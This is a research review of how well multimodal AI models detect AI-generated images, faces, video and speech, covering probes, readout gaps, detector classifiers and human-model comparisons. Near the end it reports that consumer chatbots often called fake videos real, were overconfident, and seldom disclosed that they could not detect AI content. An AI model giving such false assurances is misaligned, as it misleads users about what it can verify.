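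The grid results are easier to interpret because each grid has only one correct answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on size differences fell from 93% when they were large to 37% when they were small, close to chance for guessing among three features. Its accuracy on color fell from almost 100% to 66%, while on orientation it stayed above 96%. Even the hard color items were coarse compared with many low-level artifacts. Their colors were up to 50 units apart on a scale where black and white are 441 apart, whereas changing a gray pixel's brightness by one level, as in the example of pixel pairs, moves it by less than two units.

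*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) contains 2,612 questions about 1,758 generated images. The tasks include counting shapes, reading letters made of small squares and finding an exact match for a figure. Seven people averaged 96%, while the best of eight models averaged 50%. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Kanade and Ganu also showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet two squares and asked whether the right one was rotated relative to the left. The squares ranged from 7 to 112 pixels wide. The model never detected a 1° rotation in squares 28 pixels wide or less, but always did at 56 pixels or more. They attribute this to the encoder's patches, which they assumed to be 14 pixels wide.

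However, small squares may have been hard because a small rotation barely changes their pixels, whatever the patch size, and this explains the results just as well. Rotating a square by an angle θ shifts one end of an edge relative to the other by the square's width times sin θ. In every condition where the model always failed, this shift was less than three-quarters of a pixel. When the shift was about one pixel, the model detected 67–100% of rotations, and when it was larger, the model detected them all.

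A newer model did better on a similar test. *The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 images created for 30 simple tasks, and a later version of the paper includes Gemma-4-31B, a model from 2026. Gemma scored 67%, compared with 55% for GPT-5-mini and 32% for GPT-4o. It scored 100% on counting circles, compared with 58% for GPT-4o, but only 6% on listing the colors present, a task in which models confuse similar shades such as turquoise and blue. None of these three papers covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of December 2026 can perceive.

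### Why a low score does not locate the fault

A wrong answer may result from resizing, the encoder, the connector or the language model. Any of these could have contributed to the gap that Wu and colleagues found between general-purpose models and specialized detectors. On GenImage, their benchmark for fine traces, Qwen3-VL-32B was 76% accurate and the best detector was 97% accurate. Anthropic warns users not to rely on Claude to detect AI-generated images, but doesn't identify the step responsible.

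Dahou and colleagues tried to test encoders on their own. They compared each image's features with sentences such as "One object is different in color compared to the others" and checked which sentence matched best. On the grids, a SigLIP encoder chose correctly 55% of the time, where random choice would score 25%. On the photographs, every encoder did worse than random. But an encoder could represent the odd object clearly and still fail this test, because the test requires the features to align with a particular sentence.

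Further training can rule out some explanations. Kanade and Ganu trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 67,000 new examples of their tasks, and its accuracy in matching figures rose from 50% to 93%. Since no later step can restore lost information, most of what the model needed must have survived resizing and patching all along. The training changed both the encoder and the language model, so the improvement doesn't show which of them had caused the errors. Accuracy in reading letters rose only from 3% to 13%, so the cause of those errors could still lie at any step.

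In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the encoder's role in audio by connecting five encoders in turn to the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and training each connection in the same way. Two were Whisper encoders, trained on transcription. The other three were trained to compress and reconstruct sound, so they should preserve more acoustic detail.

The larger Whisper encoder outscored the best reconstruction encoders on tasks that depend on more than words, with 0.46 against 0.40 on recognizing emotions and 0.85 against 0.33 on describing sounds. This suggests that transcription training was not the main problem. However, the encoders also differed in architecture and training data, and none of the tasks involved synthetic speech, so Whisper may still lose traces of synthesis. For emotions and everyday sounds, simple probes often extracted the right answer from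 the encoder's features when the full model answered wrongly, so the encoder was not the only obstacle.

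## Do models miss the artifact, or do they fail to report it?

Jo and colleagues found a readout gap in audio. Since 2025, researchers have measured similar gaps with images but disagree about the cause. In most of their tests, a model has to match points or shapes across two pictures, which is not a forensic task. These tests are still the most detailed evidence on how a model can hold visual information and fail to report it.

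### What a probe measures

A linear probe takes a model's features at some chosen point and computes the score

w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers that represents an item, and answers "fake" if the score is positive. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit labeled items, then test the probe on new ones. In matching tasks they can often skip this training. They compare the features at a marked point with the features at each candidate, and the most similar candidate counts as the probe's answer. The readout gap, in percentage points, is the probe's accuracy minus the model's.

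If a probe gets 80% of a large, balanced test right, the features at that point in the model allow an accuracy of at least about 80%. But a probe can fail even when the features allow high accuracy.

A probe's success also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Suppose a model represents each picture with two numbers, one for the scene and one for the generator's trace. A photograph is (5, 0) and its generated copy is (5, 1). A probe with weights (0, 1) and constant −0.5 separates them perfectly. If the model's answer depends only on the first number, both pictures get the same verdict, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and the readout gap is 50 points. Multiplying the second number by four wouldn't change the verdict. Researchers can make similar edits inside real models to check whether an answer depends on what a probe finds.

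### Encoders that outperform the models built on them

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared four image encoders with multimodal models built from them. Each model joined one encoder to the same language model, Vicuna v1.5, and its developers had trained only the connector. The encoder inside the model was therefore identical to the encoder on its own, so any drop in accuracy had to arise after the encoder.

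One of the six tasks, low-level matching, uses two photographs of the same scene taken from different angles or in different light. A dot marks a point in the first photograph, and the judge has to pick which of four dots in the second marks the same point. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four encoders for this task and three others.

| Task | Chance | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
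|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25% | 53–82% | 17–29% | 24–25% |
| Matching parts of objects | 25% | 38–54% | 23–30% | 30–32% |
| Which object is closer | 50% | 84–89% | 62–66% | 59–62% |
| Matching art styles | 50% | 68–76% | 43–54% | 43–45% |

The models did little or no better with the real pictures than with blank ones, and they favored much the same answer letters in both cases.

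To find the cause, Fu and colleagues repeated the readout at later points and found that the information survived the connector and most of the language model's layers. Adding up to ten learned vectors in front of the prompt helped only slightly. They also trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped the most, so they identify it as the bottleneck.

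The comparison favored the readouts in one respect. For the matching tasks, the researchers gave the readouts the dots' locations, whereas the models had to find the dots in the picture.

The encoder may cause some of the failures in models whose developers retrain it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which uses a retrained SigLIP encoder. The original SigLIP beat the retrained version on all six probing tasks. In the task of matching parts of objects, the original encoder scored 41.6% and the retrained one, measured after the connector, scored 36.9%. The best point inside the language model reached 46.1%, so later layers can make information easier to extract, although choosing the best of many points inflates that figure. In a third of the art-style questions from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, the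 language model contained the right information but answered wrongly.

Attention patterns support the same conclusion. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deeper layers of multimodal models often attend to the right part of a picture even when the model's answer is wrong. In the same paper, masking the image to highlight those regions raised accuracy in four families of open models without further training.

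### Unfamiliar shapes and missing names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLMs Need Words* that the gap arises because models turn what they see into words and then compare the words. This works for a bicycle's pedal, which has a common name, but not for the joint between two tubes of its frame.

The first test used about 23,000 questions on matching points across real objects, and roughly half involved points with a well-known name. Qwen3-VL-8B did better when it reasoned step by step, answering 65.3% of the named questions and 47.9% of the unnamed ones correctly. A probe on its features scored 68.6% and 61.6%, so the model trailed the probe by 3.3 percentage points with names and 13.7 without. This gap was larger for unnamed points in five of the six models in the main comparison. The exception, InternVL3.5-2B, was only slightly above chance when it answered directly.

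Real photographs vary in many ways besides nameability, so Shahgir and colleagues also built simpler tests. One compared ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, with random closed curves that they call squiggles. Another compared celebrities whom the models recognized with synthetic people who have no name. The same generator produced the test pictures of the celebrities and the synthetic people, so its artifacts could not explain a difference between the two groups. Random guessing would score 25% in every test.

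| Model and items | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, common shapes | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

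Step-by-step reasoning gave the 2B model a nearly perfect score on common shapes but lowered the 8B model's score on squiggles by 19.4 points. The drop probably happened because squiggles have no agreed description, so the model invented descriptions in its written reasoning and was misled by them.

The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a model's features at each layer into the nearest word. In Gemma 3 12B, a patch of a star first gave unrelated words, then "triangle" and "pointed", then "star". A patch of a squiggle gave "legs".

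Some results fit the explanation less well than others. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was almost the same for celebrities (7.6 points) and unknown faces (8.4). When Qwen3-VL-2B answered directly, its gap was about 45 points for both common shapes and squiggles. Names closed that model's gap only when it could reason in words. The larger models had a bigger gap for squiggles than for common shapes even when they answered directly, but common shapes were so easy for Qwen3-VL-8B that almost no gap was possible.

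The strongest evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment in which Shahgir and colleagues trained two models to name each squiggle. Each training task showed a single image, so the models never practised comparing two pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on the matching test still rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects, 70.2% with human names and 62.8% with random strings such as "5F1FT3". Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 30.5% to between 41.0% and 65.1%, with random strings working best. After this training, the models reasoned, for example, that the marked shape and option D were both a "brick".

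The model could also learn to match shapes without being taught names for them. After training on 1,000 examples of squiggle matching instead, Qwen3-VL-2B got 98.7% of new squiggles right. Mazes were not in the training examples, yet its accuracy on small ones rose from 34.2% to 99.4%. On the most complex squiggles and mazes, it reached only 61–63%. The words that the logit lens found for the shapes were less distinct than after training with ordinary names, although accuracy was higher. This suggests that the model had learned to compare the shapes directly.

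### When the probe sees only what the model sees

Seven months later, *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) challenged how earlier work had measured the gap. The earlier probes compared features at locations the researchers supplied. If the matching shapes are exact copies, as in Zhang's version of the squiggle test, this comparison is nearly perfect as soon as the image leaves the encoder. It shows that two sets of pixels are identical, but reveals little about what the model has inferred.

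Zhang instead put a probe at the position where the model produces its answer, so the probe had no more information than the model had there. He also corrected the model's answers for any fixed preference for particular letters. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the squiggle questions correctly, and the probe answered 64% correctly. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the model scored 31% and the probe 36%, a gap of about 5 points compared with 45 in the earlier study.

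The gap also hardly depended on whether the shapes could be named. It differed between squiggles and nameable shapes by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 2.8 points for the 2B model. Names raised the accuracy of the answers and of the probe by similar amounts. After the correction for letter preferences, the 8B model's gap was 21.3 points for squiggles and 19.0 for nameable shapes. The 2B model's gap was 6.0 points for squiggles and about zero for nameable shapes, so names may have had a small effect in that model.

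Qwen3-VL-8B also failed the task on some shapes it could name. It could name the marked shape about 82% of the time and, given a name, always found the right letter, but it answered the combined question correctly only 63% of the time.

Zhang found that models lose the answer at different points in different tasks. The table compares three readings from Qwen3-VL-8B. The figures in the last column are approximate.

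| Task | Model's answer | Probe at answer position | Readout from marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of squiggles | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 77% | 80% | 86% |
| Same part of two different objects | 44% | 43% | 60% |

With exact copies, the model compares the shapes and the result reaches the answer position, but the output doesn't use it. To test this, Zhang removed the signal the probe had found, or made it up to four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, as in the invented example of the two-number model. With parts of different objects, the image features hold useful information, but the model compares them only weakly and the result never reaches the answer position, so a better readout there would not help.

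The encoder processes the two pictures separately, so the language model has to compare them, using attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that link the second picture to the first. When he spread their attention evenly over the first picture, accuracy on squiggles and scene points fell by 17–32 points. The same change to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. Accuracy on parts of objects barely changed when he altered the linking heads, so the untrained models hardly used them for that task.

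Training only those heads (about 0.02% of the model's parameters) on 2,000 questions raised accuracy on parts of objects from 43% to 71% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 35% to 61% for InternVL3.5-8B. It also improved performance on matching points in a scene, which the training did not include.

But the choice of heads explains only a little of this gain. Training random heads in the same layers brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 68%, and spreading a similar number of trained parameters across all layers brought it to 79%. The targeted repair also lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score on squiggles from 53% to 37%. Zhang reports that such results failed to meet criteria he had set in advance.

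### What the two accounts leave open

Both papers found information in the models' features that their answers did not reflect, and both found that names made questions easier. In both, modest training also produced large gains with the same architecture. The models therefore received enough detail for these tasks but lost it after the encoder.

Zhang disagrees with Shahgir and colleagues about whether a missing name causes the readout gap. Some of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Shahgir and colleagues let models reason in words and compared the better of two answers with a probe that was given the locations. Zhang used a single direct answer and removed the probe's advantage. The tests also differed in difficulty, since Qwen3-VL-8B got almost every common shape right in the earlier study but only 63% in the later one. Testing both kinds of probe on the same questions, with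 and without step-by-step answers, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

The size of the gap also changes quickly. Fu and colleagues' models scored 17–29% on BLINK's questions about matching points in two views of a scene, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67% without extra training. Zhang found that the gap on copied shapes was smaller in the 32B version of Qwen3-VL than in the 8B version, but the gaps on the real photographs were about the same. All of these studies used open models, because researchers need a model's weights to probe it, so they don't show how large the gap is in Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

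If the problem is a lack of names, a model might do better at forensic work after learning a label for each trace, because a generator's faint grid or spectral upturn has no everyday name. If the problem is in comparing images or in getting the information to the answer, a label alone may not help much. The heads that Zhang identified may not matter when a model judges one picture, because there is no second picture to compare.

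### Small classifiers on general encoders

Image classification also shows a gap between what models encode and what they report. Mitra and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* that multimodal models with billions of parameters classify images less accurately than small encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP. But features from inside the same large models make effective classifiers.

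In 2026, several groups applied this idea to AI-generated images by training a small classifier on top of a frozen general encoder. *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) trained a single linear layer on Perception Encoder (PE), which had learned from images and captions. The training set had only 10,000 images, with fakes from a few representative generators. On a new test with 28 generators and modern photographs, the classifier caught 94.4% of the fakes and correctly identified 98.3% of the photographs as real. On an older benchmark, AIGIBench, it was 89.4% accurate, compared with 79.4% for the best earlier detector, which was trained on 288,000 images. However, it caught a smaller share of the fakes on AIGIBench, 80.1%, than on the new test.

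A linear classifier can also perform poorly on good features. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a plain linear classifier on PE features, using fakes from only one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its balanced accuracy averaged 84.8% across nine sets of images from online sources, although other analyses of the same features clearly separated real from generated images.

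Their remedy, Semantic Prototype Calibration, changes only where training starts. For each class k, the classifier computes

zₖ = x · pₖ + bₖ

where x holds the image's features, pₖ is a direction that represents the class, and bₖ is a constant. The higher score wins. An ordinary probe starts with random directions. Cai and colleagues started with the encoder's own features for the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo", then trained the classifier as before. PE's average rose to 92.9%. With another encoder, MoEViE, it rose from 81.4% to 98.5%, ahead of the best specialized detector in the comparison, at 97.2%. Part of MoEViE's gain came from a different training setting. With the setting held constant, the new starting point was worth 10.6 points instead of 17.1.

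Wording matters here too. Without training, the two phrases alone gave 86.5% with PE and 91.6% with MoEViE. Swapping them before training reduced PE's final result to 38.7%, well below chance. The method helped only the three encoders that already linked generated images most closely with "AI generated". Of the other two, OpenCLIP linked these images with "modern design" and got worse, while SigLIP 2 linked them with "genuine" and did not change. The successful encoders may have learned the link from captions that label pictures as AI-generated.

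Guo, Dong and Gu (2026), in *Reading, Not Adapting*, improved the readout without using words. Their detector, ReMoT, runs an image, and a version of it split into coarse and fine detail, through two frozen copies of DINOv3, an encoder trained without captions. A few learned vectors collect information from every layer, whereas a plain probe uses only the last. With only 3,074 trained parameters, ReMoT averaged 91.2% across eight groups of tests, compared with 84.2% for the plain probe. Adapting the encoder as well raised the number of trained parameters to about 2.4 million and lowered the average to 70.5%. All the training fakes came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the adapted encoder may have learned features specific to that generator.

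### What these classifiers detect

These results don't prove that the encoders capture low-level artifacts, because a classifier can use any difference between its real and fake training images. Lee and colleagues saw this when they trained their linear layer on a dataset with mostly older photographs. The layer correctly labeled 99.5% of the fakes in a social media collection but only 41.8% of the real pictures. It had apparently learned to treat modern, high-resolution photographs as fake. Adding newer photographs to the training set largely solved the problem.

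Classifiers could detect Pandey's autoencoder copies from the middle layers of DINOv3 but not from its last layer. The plain probe in Guo, Dong and Gu's comparison used the last layer and still averaged 84.2% on ordinary generated images, so it was probably using other clues, such as style, lighting or composition. ReMoT has access to earlier layers, which may give it more of the low-level traces, but its tests did not separate these traces from the other clues.

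The three detection papers also don't directly measure a readout gap for generated images, because they compare their classifiers with other detectors rather than with a multimodal model that uses the same encoder. Results on the GenImage benchmark allow a rough estimate. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B, whose encoder is a version of SigLIP 2, was 76% accurate, while Cai and colleagues' plain probe on SigLIP 2 reached a balanced accuracy of 93.9%.

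The difference of about 18 points is only suggestive, because the probe had labeled examples from GenImage while Qwen3-VL-32B worked from a prompt, and the two encoders were not identical. File formats may also have helped the probe. A plain probe on DINOv3 scored 96.7% on GenImage in a test by Cai and colleagues, but 87.7% in a test by Guo, Dong and Gu, who had compressed the fakes as JPEGs to reduce clues from file format.

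### Perceiving without reporting

In the matching tasks, models that seemed unable to perceive something often had the information in their features but could not put it into words or otherwise use it in their answers. The same is plausible for generated images, since small classifiers do well with general encoders. It can't be true of traces that resizing or encoding has already erased. A model's written reasons can't replace a probe, because they come from the same output that failed to use the information.

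These results also make the distinction between general-purpose models and specialized detectors less clear. A specialized detector may be just a general encoder with a classifier of a few thousand trained parameters on top, and a company that already runs the encoder could add such a classifier at little cost. The labeled examples would then matter most, because they determine whether the classifier learns to recognize the generator's traces or the age of the photographs.

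## How well do general-purpose models spot synthetic images, video and speech?

People who use a general-purpose model to check a picture upload it, ask whether it is real and read the answer, rather than training a classifier on the model's features. Researchers and journalists have tested this use with photographs, faces, videos and speech. The most detailed test, by Tan and colleagues, uses the kind of photograph that people submit in consumer disputes.

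### Photographs offered as evidence

Tan and colleagues built the SLED-1400 dataset from 200 real photographs and 1,200 fakes. The photographs cover ten categories, such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts, with 20 in each. They left out studio shots and preferred pictures with uneven lighting, motion blur or poor framing, as real evidence often has. GPT-4o wrote a prompt describing each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from every prompt. The fakes therefore show much the same scenes as the photographs, so a judge can't tell them apart by subject alone.

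GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B each judged all 1,400 images once. The 136 lay people each judged ten real and ten generated images and could not zoom in. The table leaves out the few "unsure" answers.

| Measure | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught: Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 100% | 100% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
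| Fakes caught: Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| Fakes caught: Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 70.0% | 58.0% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Fakes caught: GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 28.0% | 24.5% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Fakes caught: Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Fakes caught: Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| All fakes caught | 65.4% | 57.8% | 53.8% | 32.2% | 32.4% |
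| Real photographs passed | 64.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| d′ | 0.76 | 3.01 | 2.90 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Criterion c | −0.02 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 1.63 |

The last two rows are calculated from the overall rates. No model flagged any of the 200 real photographs, so the calculation uses a false-alarm rate of 0.5/201 instead of 0/200.

People were right 64.8% of the time and mistook photographs for fakes about as often as they mistook fakes for photographs. By d′, every model separated the two far better than people did, yet on average the models caught only 44.1% of the fakes. Their high criteria show that they leaned strongly toward answering "real". Tan and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from training, which may penalize a model for confidently calling a real picture fake. The training data may also contain few images from the newest generators.

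### What the pooled scores hide

The models' performance varied widely by generator, so the 44.1% average doesn't describe how they did on most of them. They caught an average of 97.6% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. On the two easiest generators alone, they averaged 92%. Their balanced accuracy was 72% on the full set but 53% on the hardest generator, barely above chance.

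The pooled d′ is misleading for the same reason. The same correction applied to Gemini-3-Pro-Image alone gives a d′ of 1.74 for Gemini 3 Flash, 1.35 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.70 for GPT-5.1 and 0.57 for Qwen3-VL.

Even the lower values are generous, because GPT-5.1 caught only three of this generator's 200 fakes and Qwen3-VL caught two. Three images picked at random from these fakes and the 200 photographs would all be fakes about one time in eight, so the test provides no good evidence that either model could perceive anything wrong with these pictures. Gemini 3 Flash caught 28 fakes with no false alarms, which is not luck. But it may have noticed nothing wrong with the other 172, in which case a lower threshold would mostly add false alarms.

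People showed a weak ability to tell the hardest generator's fakes from real photographs, with a d′ of about 0.3. They flagged 48.5% of the fakes and 35.8% of the real photographs. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance, but someone flagging images at random at the 35.8% rate would catch about 36% of the fakes, not 50%.

Every judge, human or model, found Qwen-Image-Plus's images the easiest to identify as fake and Gemini-3-Pro-Image's the hardest. Resizing can't explain such differences. GPT-5.1 caught 95.4% of Qwen-Image-Plus's fakes but 5.0% of GPT-Image-1.5's, although both generators produced images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which GPT-5.1 shrinks by the same amount. The models probably relied mostly on flaws that people can also see, because there would be little reason to expect them to have such similar difficulties to people if they were detecting traces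 in the pixels.

People and models still differed in which flaws they noticed. One generated picture showed burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models called it real with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7. But people also mistook 51.3% of the real receipts for fakes, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. Gemini 3 Flash classified 90% of the receipt images correctly.

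Three older specialized detectors did worse than the general-purpose models. UnivFD, from 2023, caught none of the fakes, CNNDetect, from 2020, caught 1.2%, and a publicly available detector based on a vision transformer caught 9.2%. All three correctly labeled at least 97.5% of the photographs as real. They are not a fair sample of current detectors, since CNNDetect and UnivFD predate all six generators by years.

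The catch rates also depend on the threshold, which Tan and colleagues fixed at a score of 0.5. In *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), one detector reached an AUROC of about 0.92 on one generator's images but caught only 35% of them at that threshold.

### Confidence and shared errors

People were more accurate when they were more confident. Their answers were right about 30% of the time at level 2 of the seven-point confidence scale and 82% at level 7. For the models, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at level 5 but 29% at level 7. Between levels 6 and 7, accuracy fell from 66% to 21% for Qwen3-VL, from 91% to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 72% to 55% for Gemini 3 Flash.

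To measure calibration, Tan and colleagues converted each confidence rating k into a probability of being right, 0.5 + (k − 1)/12, so that level 1 means a guess and level 7 means certainty. The gap between this probability and actual accuracy averaged 0.20 for people and 0.32 to 0.54 for the models. GPT-5.1 answered "unsure" nine times in 1,400, and the other models never did.

The models' confidence looks worse here than it would in a balanced test because six of every seven images were fake. With that mix, a model biased toward answering "real" will usually be wrong when it gives that answer. About one in five of GPT-5.1's "real" answers was correct. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the same hit and false-alarm rates would make about 60% of those answers correct.

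Comparing two AUROCs is a better way to check whether a judge's confidence adds information to its verdict. The first uses only the yes-or-no verdict and equals the judge's balanced accuracy. Tan and colleagues calculated the second from the verdict and confidence together.

| Judge | AUROC, verdict only | AUROC, verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 0.78 |
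| GPT-5.1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.65 | 0.69 |

GPT-5.1's confidence was far too high but still informative, because it tended to be lower when the model wrongly called a fake real. Using Qwen3-VL's confidence made the ranking worse. Anyone adjusting for these models' caution would need to calibrate each one separately on images of known origin.

Asking several models doesn't help much, because they tend to miss the same fakes. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes and caught the same 27.4%. If their errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 10% and 4%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models are too alike for a vote among them to replace a person.

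Most of this overlap, however, comes from differences between generators. Even if the models' errors were independent within each generator, at the rates in the first table, all four would miss the same fake about 29% of the time and catch the same fake about 24% of the time. Only the rest of the overlap requires the models to share errors on particular pictures. A vote would fail on the hardest generator either way, since no model caught more than 14% of its fakes.

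People's errors overlapped less with the models' errors than the models' errors did with each other. Across images, correctness correlated at 0.26–0.34 between people and a single model, and at 0.66–0.84 between two models. Part of this gap is noise, because each image had only two or three human judgments on average. Still, most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of images, the reverse was true on 10.4%, and both majorities were wrong on 15.2%.

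### Generated faces, alone and in pairs

*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models in December 2025 on 50 photographs of faces and 350 fakes, 50 from each of seven generators that were among the highest-ranked at the time. The models judged single images as real or generated. They also had to pick the fake from pairs of one photograph and one fake, shown in random order, which removes the problem of caution.

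| Model | Single images | Pairs | Single images, Gemini 3 fakes | Pairs, Gemini 3 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 67.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 69.4% | 45.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.6% | 45.5% | 40.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 61.3% | 36.2% | 26.0% |
| Seed 1.6 | 56.8% | 55.7% | 47.7% | 38.7% |

Scores also depended heavily on the generator. On single images, the six models averaged 80.6% when the fakes came from Flux.2 Pro and 50.4% when they came from Gemini 3. Salamon and colleagues interpret the lower figure as close to random chance, but it averages two models that scored 66–68% and four that scored 36–48%. These percentages also don't separate missed fakes from false alarms, so a tendency to answer "real" may have lowered some of them.

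Testing with pairs rules out such a bias. GPT-5.2 found the Gemini 3 fake in 80% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 found it in 21.3% and GPT-4o in 26.0%. The latter two mistook the real photograph for the fake in about three-quarters of pairs or more, so they must have perceived some difference and misread it. Untrained people made the same kind of mistake with StyleGAN3 faces in Gray and colleagues' experiment. An average near 50% can therefore hide models that perceive a difference but interpret it in opposite ways.

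Giving the models a real photograph for comparison did not reliably help. The three GPT models gained 3.0 to 4.9 percentage points, but GPT-5.2's gain was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 lost 17.1 points, a significant decline, and did worse on images from all seven generators. Salamon and colleagues suggest that the second image may interfere with Gemini's judgment, but they did not test this.

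Even the GPT gains may not show that the photograph was useful as a reference. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an unbiased judge's accuracy is

single images: Φ(d′/2)

pairs: Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Pairs are easier because each image supplies its own evidence. If GPT-5.2's 78.8% came from an even mix of real and fake images, its d′ would be about 1.6, which predicts 87% on pairs. It scored 82.5%.

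The study also tested whether Gemini relies on watermarks to recognize Gemini images. It flagged as fake 100% of those that had both a visible logo and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. After the researchers cropped out the logo, it flagged 90%. When they also passed the cropped images through another generator at low strength to disrupt SynthID, it flagged 100% again. Salamon and colleagues conclude that watermarks are not essential and that SynthID may mask visible flaws. But they acknowledge that the second generator may have added flaws of its own. These image sets were also all fake, so a model that labeled images fake more readily would have scored just as well.

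Models seem to be improving quickly. In the single-image test, GPT-4o scored 58.3%, GPT-5 64.5% and GPT-5.2 78.8%. Kim and colleagues' finding that the strongest models outperformed young adults on portraits also suggests improvement. The SLED-1400 and face studies did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so their scores are better evidence of how much results depend on the generator than of what current models can do.

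### When easy clues are removed

Models can also seem better at detection than they are when the real and fake images in a test differ in subject, sharpness or composition. To reduce these differences, Gushchin and colleagues selected 60,000 photographs and 70,000 generated images that closely matched in content and appearance. They kept images from regions of a 12-dimensional feature space where real and generated images were about equally common, and favored generators whose images were hardest to detect.

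Across 18 open models tested without training, the median AUROC was 0.625, and the best, from Qwen3-VL-235B, was 0.734. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, caution can't explain these scores. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score of the 8B version of Qwen3-VL from 0.706 to 0.613.

The researchers also altered each image one to five times, using changes such as compression, blur, noise and cropping, to imitate what happens to pictures online. The median AUROC fell to 0.538, close to chance, and the best, from Gemma-4 31B, was 0.622. The alterations led to more false alarms and fewer missed synthetic images. A model that rarely flags clean images as synthetic may therefore flag too many real ones after people have compressed and shared them.

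### Chatbots, videos and web searches

Consumer chatbots can combine what they perceive in a file with what they find online, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the chatbot detected an artifact.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested three chatbots on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). Its analysts made 20 videos illustrating false claims and removed Sora's moving logo with a free online tool. They uploaded each video with and without the logo and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", for 40 prompts per version.

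| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo | Disclosed that it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

Some of the failures were refusals to answer rather than false assurances. The test included no real videos, so it gives no false-alarm rate or d′, and a chatbot could have passed every prompt by calling everything fake. The result still matters to users because the chatbots seldom told them about their limited ability to detect fakes. An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. Yet when an analyst asked ChatGPT about a fake video of preloaded digital IDs on British phones, it replied that the video did not appear to be AI-generated.

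Reading the logo, a visible label, is a different skill from detecting low-level artifacts. Grok detected the logo on one video and attributed the clip to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. The logo may have improved the chatbots' answers both by serving as a direct clue and by prompting them, as it seemed to, to search more thoroughly for fact checks.

Searching can also make a fake seem more credible. ChatGPT and Gemini accepted a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old as real. They said that news sources confirmed the event or were consistent with it. Even if such reports existed, they would not show that the footage was genuine.

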